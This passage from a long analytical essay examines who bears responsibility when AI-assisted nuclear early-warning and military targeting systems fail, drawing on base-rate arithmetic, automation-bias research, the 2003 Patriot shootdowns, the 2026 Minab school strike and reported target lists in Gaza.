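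It is also unusually hard to measure how often a missile-warning model would miss an attack, because no country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. The model would have to detect about 300 attacks in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. Developers can estimate how often it raises false alarms, because satellites record harmless events every day.

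Missile tests give developers some recordings of real launches, but data on a mass attack can come only from simulation. Tamburrini discusses synthetic data as one way to address the shortage. A model trained on it learns what the simulation's designers thought an attack would look like. The test data that reached NORAD's live computers in November 1979 might have closely matched such training examples.

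Peacetime tests also do not reproduce a crisis. Borning noted that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet warning systems had never operated with both sides on high alert. He saw no way to test the systems fully without creating several dangerous crises.

Older software had a written specification, which an inquiry could check for omissions. In the Moon alarm of 1960, according to Borning, the system reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty because nobody had thought of the Moon when specifying what the system should do. In a learned model, training examples partly replace the specification. The equivalent omission is a type of event missing from perhaps millions of recordings, and no one may ever have decided to leave it out.

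### Reasons that people cannot read

The same training makes the model's reasoning opaque. Tamburrini gives the example of recognising a cat in a picture. People look for whiskers, ears and a tail. A neural network, a common type of learned model, may respond to scattered groups of pixels that mean nothing to a person, and it does not reach its answer by steps that someone could read and check.

AI can also make mistakes that no human would. Researchers have made a neural network classify a school bus as an ostrich by altering the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Tamburrini argues that nobody can rule out similar errors in warning systems, though he does not claim that they have this particular weakness. An opponent might also try to deceive the sensors, in which case part of the responsibility would lie outside the state that received the warning. An investigator who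 cannot tell why the model raised the alarm will find it harder to distinguish deception from an ordinary mistake.

An opaque AI system makes it harder for an officer to check a warning before a launch and for an inquiry to assign responsibility afterward. Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking an AI warning may use up the time that faster processing was supposed to save, especially if the people checking want to understand the system's reasons. Whether an officer deserves blame for skipping the check depends on whether the job allowed for one. An inquiry has more time, but it needs to know whether the developer ignored a visible weakness or missed one that competent engineers would also have missed. Others could assess Petrov's explanation of why he doubted the report of five missiles, but an AI system's confidence score gives an inquiry much less to assess.

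### Changes after the test

The developer in the false-warning case may have updated the model after the tester passed it. Changing software after testing was also a problem before AI. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50% of software fixes introduce a new error. In one of his examples, engineers fixed a timing fault in the space shuttle's computers and created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when switched on. The new error delayed the first launch.

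In conventional software, engineers can often identify the lines they changed and test the parts that depend on them, but retraining a learned model may alter its behaviour on events unrelated to the reason for the update. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples produced surprisingly large differences in a tumour detector's performance.

If a model is updated after testing and the new version fails, the tester can truthfully say that this version was never tested, and the developer can say that the update improved average accuracy. The model may also become less reliable without an update, because new satellites or a new type of rocket can change the data it receives. Unless somebody is responsible for deciding when to repeat the tests, the model may fail even though both the tester and the developer did what their contracts required.

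### Who sets the alarm?

A warning model typically produces a score, and somebody sets the threshold it must reach to trigger an alarm. In an illustrative case, sensors register 1,000 ambiguous events a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attack, so an attack comes about once a century. With a low threshold, the model detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events.

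In an average year, the model produces one false alarm (1,000 × 0.001) and 0.0099 true alarms (1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.99). Only about 1% of alarms are therefore real (0.0099 ÷ 1.0099), even though the model classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more attacks.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
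|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless events that raise an alarm | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms | About one a year | About one a decade |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 1% | About 8% |
| Attacks missed | One in 100 | One in 10 |

The confidence score on the officer's screen may hide all this. If the developer trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, its scores would be calibrated for a world where half of all events are attacks. In that world, a low-threshold alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, so the officer could see a score of 99.9% when the actual chance of an attack was about 1%. Developers can correct the scores only if they know how common attacks are, and for nuclear attacks they have to guess.

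If a second sensor had the same error rates, erred independently of the first, and also raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise from about 1% to about 91%. But if a model merges both sensors' data into one alarm, the officer may be unable to tell whether the sensors agreed independently.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance that an ambiguous event is an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, a single low-threshold alarm has about an even chance of being real, even though the software and the score may be the same as on a quiet day. Someone has to decide whether to adjust for the crisis, and the adjustment depends on a political estimate that sensors cannot supply.

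Choosing the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack detected. In the example, moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 0.9 false alarms a year and prevents 0.0009 missed attacks, which is 1,000 extra false alarms for each additional attack detected. Whether this is worth it depends on how likely a false alarm is to end in a launch, and on what the state would lose if it learned of an attack only from the explosions. A state whose submarines could retaliate afterwards has less reason to choose the low threshold. Engineers can calculate the ratio, but whether to accept it is a moral choice about whose lives to put at risk.

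By the time of an inquiry, someone's choice of a setting that would produce about one false alarm a year may look like a technical fault. Officials can say that the computer malfunctioned, and the developer can answer that the model stayed within its specified error rate. Neither has said who chose that rate. Cooper and colleagues warn against treating a margin of error as a fixed property of a system when people decided what it should be. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes the injury but intends nothing.

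The person who set the threshold may still have a good defence, because a low threshold is reasonable if trained officers examine every alarm and reject nearly all the false ones. But the officers may assume that the commander would never have approved a system whose alarms were nearly always false. Each side is relying on a safeguard that the other was supposed to provide, and the inquiry would have to find out whether anyone told them otherwise.

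Designers could show the officer a probability instead of a fixed alarm. That would move the decision to the officer, who would have to make it within minutes. The probability would still depend on somebody's estimate of how common attacks are.

Older warning systems also needed thresholds for raising an alarm, but with a learned model, developers can set part of the threshold during training, when they choose how heavily to penalise a missed attack compared with a false alarm. They may record that choice as a routine engineering setting that no commander ever sees. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) treats the way such trade-offs are encoded as a question of values. It also quotes the Pentagon's principle that its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. That principle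 rules out blaming the machine, but it does not identify which of them must answer for the threshold.

### Evidence behind two locks

Tracing a failure to a person requires documents, and states have long kept their failures secret. Borning reports that the American false alarms became public only after hints leaked to the press, and that the Pentagon said it would not have disclosed them otherwise. He could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in the same way, even though he published more than three years after Petrov's alarm, which the Soviet Union had kept secret.

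Commercial secrecy is part of the barrier that Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues describe suppliers of AI systems who refuse independent audits, claiming that these would expose trade secrets. They add that manufacturers sometimes blame the user, as in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving software. In the false-warning case, a manufacturer could similarly say that the officer misunderstood the confidence score. To judge that claim, the inquiry would have to see how the company had explained the score and what training the officer had received.

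Military and commercial secrecy together make a failure even harder to trace. The military may hold the sensor data while the developer holds the training records, and a third company may own the underlying general-purpose model. An investigator with access to only one of these could confirm that something went wrong without learning where. Outsiders have even less to work with. Tamburrini notes that the lack of declassified information about current warning systems makes it difficult even to weigh the benefits and risks of adding AI.

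### Replaying the warning

Much of this could be traced if the military kept the exact version of the model, its settings and the incoming sensor data. Investigators could then run the warning again without the radar data, with a higher threshold or with the version the tester approved, and see whether the alarm disappeared. Cooper and colleagues, though concerned about the problem of many hands, regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

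Investigators cannot rerun a human decision with different inputs. Nobody can repeat Petrov's five minutes with six missiles on the screen instead of five, and most of what is publicly known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. Failures in older computers were not always easier to reconstruct. The NORAD board of 1979 never reproduced the exact failure it was investigating. A well-recorded AI system could therefore leave better evidence of what happened than either the officers who used it or the computers it replaced, provided that it recorded the data before anyone knew they mattered and that the records survived.

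A replay is better at showing what caused a failure than who was at fault. It might show that a higher threshold would have prevented the alarm, but not whether the commander understood the trade-off or approved a setting that nobody had explained. It can also make the error look easier to foresee than it was. Once investigators know which input triggered the alarm, they may conclude that the tester should have tried it, although before the warning it was one of an enormous number of possible inputs. Dated notes on which tests people proposed, and why they rejected some, would help investigators judge whether the tester was careless or unlucky.

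## Can the person who accepts the machine's warning fairly be blamed?

Unlike the developer and the tester, the officer in the false-warning case could have stopped that warning before it reached the country's leader. A replay might show that the model misread the sensor data, but people would still ask why the officer believed the warning. Whether it is fair to blame the officer depends on what they could see, how much time they had to check it, and what their training and superiors encouraged.

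### Minutes saved and minutes spent

Faster detection gives a leader more time to think only if checking the AI's output takes less time than the detection saves. Amoroso and colleagues warn that it might not, but they offer no measurements. The table uses invented figures, in minutes, for a 27-minute missile flight and a state that wants to be able to launch before impact.

| Step | Older software | AI, with a slow check | AI, with quick confirmation by radar |
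|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify the launch | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Check the warning | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Brief the leader | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Send orders and launch | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left for the decision | 7 | 5 | 10 |

With the slow check, the AI recognises the missile three minutes sooner than the older software, but officers spend five more minutes checking its output, so the leader loses two minutes. Only the extra checking matters here, because officers had to check the older software's warnings too. In this example, the leader gains time whenever the extra checking takes less than three minutes.

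The argument fails if independent radars can confirm the launch as quickly as before. But software cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, so an earlier satellite alarm may just mean a longer wait for the radars. The argument also matters less to a state prepared to wait for the first explosions, because its officers can keep checking. It matters most for a missile from a nearby submarine, which may leave only a few minutes in total.

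Officers could also save time by skipping the check, which would leave the leader 14 minutes instead of the five left after the slow check. An officer who does this may sincerely believe that giving the leader more time matters more than checking the warning, which makes it harder to tell carelessness from a defensible judgement.

### Why people go along with a machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias. A person may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or may follow the system when it is wrong. In early warning, the first would mean missing an attack and the second forwarding a false alarm.

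Amoroso and colleagues explain the bias partly with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast and slow thinking. Under pressure, people rely on what is in front of them and neglect information they would have to look for. They also tend to stay close to the first answer they hear. In a warning centre, the alarm is on the screen, while the absence of a radar echo is easy to overlook. But some people accept a system's advice mainly when it confirms what they already believed, so an officer who expects an attack may be the least likely to question a warning of one.

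Long reliance on automation can also weaken the skills a person needs to catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall, despite the computer's warnings. Later analyses raised the concern that pilots had become too dependent on automation. Early-warning officers have less real experience to draw on than pilots, who fly every week, because no officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack on the screen.

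An officer may also have a selfish reason to agree with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues quote an argument by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, that people who override a system will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong, but can blame the AI if they accept its bad advice.

How much this matters depends on how often the alarms are real. Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding blame, and only 1% of alarms are real, as with the low alarm threshold in the earlier example. Forwarding an alarm is then a mistake 99 times in 100, so the officer will forward every alarm only if the blame for dismissing a real attack is more than 99 times as heavy as the blame for forwarding a false alarm. In a crisis, when about half of the alarms might be real, even slightly heavier blame for dismissing a real attack is enough. The incentive to agree with the machine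 is therefore strongest in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

### What an experiment in nine countries found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to AI advice on a military task. The study surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft.

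In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. There were only two possible answers, so if correct and incorrect recommendations were equally common, about half of the recommendations matched what the participant had already said. Assuming that few people abandoned an answer the adviser had just confirmed, participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

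Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more likely to follow its advice. The researchers estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on its advice 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after advice from AI, compared with 18% of those who got every round right.

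Participants did not generally follow the AI's advice more often than the human analyst's. They followed the human more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and the AI more often when the researchers described the adviser as still in testing.

These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer on good advice. The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, but the survey could not reproduce an officer's training, chain of command or fear of a nuclear attack. The survey is evidence that advice sways many people in a quick identification task, depending on their experience and confidence, but it cannot show how often a trained officer would forward a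 false missile warning.

### When people distrust a machine that is right

The opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for it, and it can be just as deadly. In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

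The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Navy training favoured human judgement over the system's. A rule that officers must always distrust the machine would therefore not have saved the airliner. Such a rule would also be unsafe in early warning, because an officer who rejected every alarm would be right nearly every time but would miss a real attack.

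Accepting a false warning is not by itself evidence of fault, even if the officer could have rejected it. An inquiry has to ask whether the officer had a reason to doubt it at the time.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them, either automatically or after a person approves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot classified targets by criteria that people had programmed, so the two cases are weak evidence about machine learning, but better evidence about people who have to approve a machine's judgement quickly.

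In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British inquiry's findings.

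The crew did query the aircraft with an electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know about it. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

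The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the system classified the aircraft to when it was destroyed, which probably includes the interceptor's flight. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But they believed a missile was heading for them, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

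The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and it listed eight contributory factors:

- classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the crew faced only Iraq's
- rules of engagement that did not protect friendly aircraft from such a mistake
- the crew's firing doctrine and training
- the battery's isolation
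- the missing IFF codes
- the Tornado's faulty IFF
- flight routes planned without regard to the Patriots' positions
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The recommendations in the published summary concern equipment, procedures and coordination. None involves punishing anyone, but the board was British and could not have disciplined the Patriot crew, who were American soldiers.

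The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot missiles shot it down in April, killing its pilot. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that US Central Command had concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If all three groups relied on similar radar data, their agreement added little evidence that it was a missile. Adding human approvers makes a system safer only if some of them have different information or a real chance to object.

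The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, it attributed the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures and criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, which required human approval to catch such errors, and a person still confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

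The Tornado's crew should have been better protected, but the case for blaming the soldiers whose missile killed them is weak. The soldiers had a minute to decide, made the check available to them and followed their training. Those who chose the broad classification criteria, or sent the battery into the field without its communications equipment, had more time to think and could have known more about the danger.

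### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the operator is blamed anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents in automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

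After accepting bad advice from an AI, an officer may be able to blame the machine when answering to superiors, who may excuse an officer who followed procedure. That defense offers little protection from newspapers and grieving families if the public blames the nearest human anyway. Before the decision, the officer is more likely to be thinking about the superiors.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software when an autonomous vehicle crashes, even if the driver was misusing it. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. This is a fairer explanation than one soldier's carelessness, but it does not identify anyone who must answer for those factors. An inquiry that refuses to make the operator take the blame for the system's failures still has to find out who set the criteria and who approved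 the training.

### Three jobs for the human

Much of the debate about operators concerns *meaningful human control*, which means control with enough time, information, understanding and authority to change the outcome. In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, identified three roles that humans must keep when autonomous weapons select and attack targets:

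- As a *fail-safe actor*, a person stops a malfunctioning weapon from harming people it should not harm.
- As an *accountability attractor*, a person is in a position to answer for the attack if it goes wrong.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, a person makes the choice about life and death, because a machine that is no moral agent would offend the victims' dignity by making it.

They reject a single standard of control for all weapons but want strict human control as the default, because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave. States could relax that default only by international agreement, for particular weapons and uses, and only if all three roles were preserved.

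Amoroso and colleagues argue that software which only gives advice does not automatically meet this standard, even though a person always makes the final decision. Time pressure, too much information and the expectations of superiors can leave that person formally in charge but unable to act as a fail-safe. They therefore propose four conditions for advisory systems. The table applies these conditions to an early-warning officer and to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

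| The person must be able to | What an early-warning officer would need | What the Patriot crew had |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the system's reading is true | A direct view of an independent sensor | The system's own radar track and one unanswered IFF query |
| Reach an informed view of its advice | The false-alarm rate, and practice with false alarms | Training that did not focus on false alarms |
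| Foresee the effects of acting on it | Knowledge of what a forwarded warning sets in motion | Knowledge that the missile would destroy the target, but no full picture of who was flying nearby |
| Filter or reject the advice | Time, authority and superiors who accept reasonable doubt | About a minute, and training to trust the system |

The three roles are safe only in combination. A state could make an officer answer for every warning without giving that officer the time or data to reject one. The officer would then be an accountability attractor who could not act as a fail-safe, and the state would have deliberately created a moral crumple zone. Promises that humans will remain accountable for nuclear decisions, such as General Cotton's to the Senate, do not rule out this arrangement unless they also specify what those humans will be able to do.

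Amoroso and colleagues recommend a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, training that encourages scepticism, and displays designed around the limits of human attention. They also want systems to slow people down before the gravest decisions, but such a delay is hard to fit into a 27-minute missile flight. A state that adopted this proposal for early warning might, in some cases, have to give up the option of launching before impact.

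### Fair blame and empty approval

Devitt distinguishes recklessness, which is foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it, from negligence, which is failing to consider the harm. An officer is reckless if they see that the radars are detecting nothing and have time to say so, but forward the warning without mentioning it. An officer is negligent if they have several minutes and a working radar display but never look at it. Either officer can fairly be blamed, even though the model made the first mistake.

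It is unfair to blame an officer who received one merged alarm with a score of 99.9%, had a minute to act and had learned to trust the system. An officer who forwarded the warning with a clear statement of doubt has also done the job, even if the leader then launched. Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that a person can reject a computer's warning within minutes, but he put the odds that the warning was real at roughly even. Admiring his decision does not mean blaming everyone who would have decided otherwise.

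An officer's approval is a formality, and adds nothing to safety, if the officer would never stop a false warning. A low rejection rate does not prove this, because the system may usually be right. The military could find out by inserting false warnings into exercises, on equipment separate from the live system, and counting how many the officers catch. It would also have to watch for pressure from superiors, who can create a shortage of time where none existed by rewarding quick approvals. Officers reportedly experienced this with AI-generated target lists in Gaza.

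If the officers catch few of the false warnings, their approval offers little protection. A commander who knows this and leaves the arrangement in place has a worse excuse than the officer, because the commander has had months to change it.

The leader who orders retaliation is in a similar position to the officer, but has even less opportunity to inspect the data. Shanahan warns that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. A leader may be excused for not asking then, but has little excuse for not having asked in the years before.

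## What do AI-assisted target lists show about responsibility?

An early-warning officer judges one alarm at a time, but targeting staff may have to approve hundreds of targets a day. States keep their nuclear targeting secret, so the better evidence comes from two conventional campaigns, the American attack on Iran in 2026 and the Israeli war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

### The school in Minab

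On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 180. Tehran Times' *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* gives 156 dead, at least 120 of them children. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iran's Press TV, gives 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* gives at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* attributes the figure of 180 to Iranian officials, and quotes a journalist who objected that only sources close to the government had confirmed any number.

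President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Within a week, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and outsiders cannot yet check their account against the inquiry's report.

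The American database still classified the school's site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The land had belonged to a neighbouring Guard naval base until 2015, but by 2017 builders had walled the school off from the base and given it its own entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

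At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. Someone in the government had the information for more than six years before the strike, but the people choosing targets did not receive it.

Several later checks could also have caught the error. Under American doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders review a proposed target. In recent years, teams of civilian-harm specialists had routinely reviewed targets too, although no rule required it. They map the civilian surroundings, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from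 ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to keep the teams out of planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

### What Maven did, and what nobody has established

Central Command planned the attack on Iran with the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose targets and coordinate operations. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how each served the aims of an operation. Before the attack, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

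Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

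The public record supports a fairly narrow conclusion about AI. If the officials are right, Maven handled the faulty entry, and some staff trusted it to do a check it did not do. Nobody has shown that a learned model examined an image of the school and mistook it for a barracks. It is also unclear whether a model ranked the site highly or the software carried it forward because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In either case, Maven could have worked as its makers intended.

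The staff's mistake differs slightly from ordinary automation bias, because they relied on the absence of a warning that Maven may never have been able to give. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract. A commander who introduces a tool has a duty to find out what the staff think it does. Palantir might share some of that duty, since its employees at Central Command's headquarters keep the software running. No published account shows that those employees knew of the misunderstanding.

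After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. If so, software could have helped protect the school, and the Pentagon could have asked for such a check before the war. The functions also create a new risk that staff may treat a target as verified whenever Maven raises no flag.

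### Old data or lost time?

One explanation is that people and stale data were to blame for the strike. This explanation has strong support because the entry had been wrong for years before anyone put it into Maven, and a planner with paper files could have copied the same mistake. American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after planners used faulty location data, long before AI of this kind existed.

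The other explanation is that speed and automation removed the last chance to correct the entry. The officials said that in the final days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, which shortened the time for finalising targets. This cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong from 2017 to 2026, but it may explain why nobody found the error in the last week.

The two explanations differ on what would have happened under the slower procedure. If targeting officers used to spend those hours opening a recent image of every site, they would probably have seen the football pitch, and condensing the work into minutes may have led to the children's deaths. If they spent the hours copying entries and matching them to the operation's aims, the school would have stayed on the list anyway. The Pentagon's report could settle this by comparing what staff did for each target before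 and after they began using Maven.

Even if speed was decisive, people could still be responsible. Fifty analysts working 20 hours each could spend an hour rechecking each of 1,000 targets. These numbers are illustrative, and the analysts may have had other urgent work. But the United States chose when to start the attack and how many sites to hit on the first day, so it largely created any shortage of time for checking. Responsibility for that shortage extends to the people who set the pace, who ranked well above the officer who approved the entry.

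### Nine months without a public report

Senators Hart and Goldwater published their report on NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 within about four months. The Minab investigators also seem to have worked out the main causes fairly quickly. In March 2026, several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it".

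By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out when the time was right, according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. By late November, the United States had not published the report, formally accepted responsibility or announced that anyone had been disciplined over the strike.

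Members of Congress have tried several ways to get answers from the Pentagon. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wanted the findings within a week. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October with questions about civilian casualties in Iran. The House version of the annual defence policy bill would make the Pentagon give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. The House clause is weak because the 30 days begin only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon says that it is not. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the final bill was still being negotiated in late November, so neither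 clause was yet law.

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, tried to hold Hegseth personally accountable. According to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*, one of the eight articles of impeachment Massie introduced in November accused Hegseth of causing the deaths at the school by dismantling safeguards that Congress had required. Hegseth dismissed the charges as partisan disagreements about policy. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* describes as effectively killing the effort. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could revive it.

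Massie's charge goes further than the known evidence, because the officials were unsure whether the missing review would have saved the school. Hegseth can still be asked to defend the cuts, because a minister who removes a safeguard owes an explanation whether or not it would have worked in a particular case.

Outside the United States, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, and Iran says it has begun proceedings in five countries. For now, Minab is mainly a case of an accountability gap. Officials have described several people and offices plausibly at fault, from whoever maintained the database to whoever kept the civilian-harm specialists out of planning, but the public cannot learn their names or hear their explanations.

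### The target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the reported problem was the human review itself. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a new AI system produced 100 a day once it was switched on during the fighting of May 2021. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, but Kochavi was comparing a quiet year with a war, when any army looks harder for targets.

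The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems in investigations for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Abraham's article on Lavender, published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

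According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred people on the list by hand, found that about 90% were marked correctly, and then approved wide use of the list. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch Lavender's mistakes only when the person marked was a woman. The officers said that the people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had taken over a militant's old telephone.

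If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours. These calculations describe the reported procedure and do not measure deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and many strikes also killed people who were not on it.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Abraham's sources had direct experience and described their own part in the killing, which makes their account more credible than hearsay, but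 outsiders cannot check the sample or the 20-second figure. The two sides disagree mainly about whether analysts examined the targets independently, which matters because a database can work as a target list if officers adopt its entries without looking further.

If the officers' account is correct, whoever approved the list knew from the sample that roughly one marking in ten was wrong and accepted that rate for decisions about killing people. They could not have known which people were wrongly marked, but they would have known there were many. This makes the reported case in Gaza easier to judge than Minab, where nobody seems to have measured how many entries were out of date. A commander could partly defend the approval by showing that officers working by hand made mistakes just as often, but nobody has published an error rate for the older method.

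The officer who spent 20 seconds on a target is also responsible, though less than the people who set up the procedure. The sources described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Someone under that pressure has less freedom than a commander, but far more than an early-warning officer facing an incoming missile, because delaying a strike on a junior militant by an hour would rarely have endangered the country.

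### From conventional lists to nuclear plans

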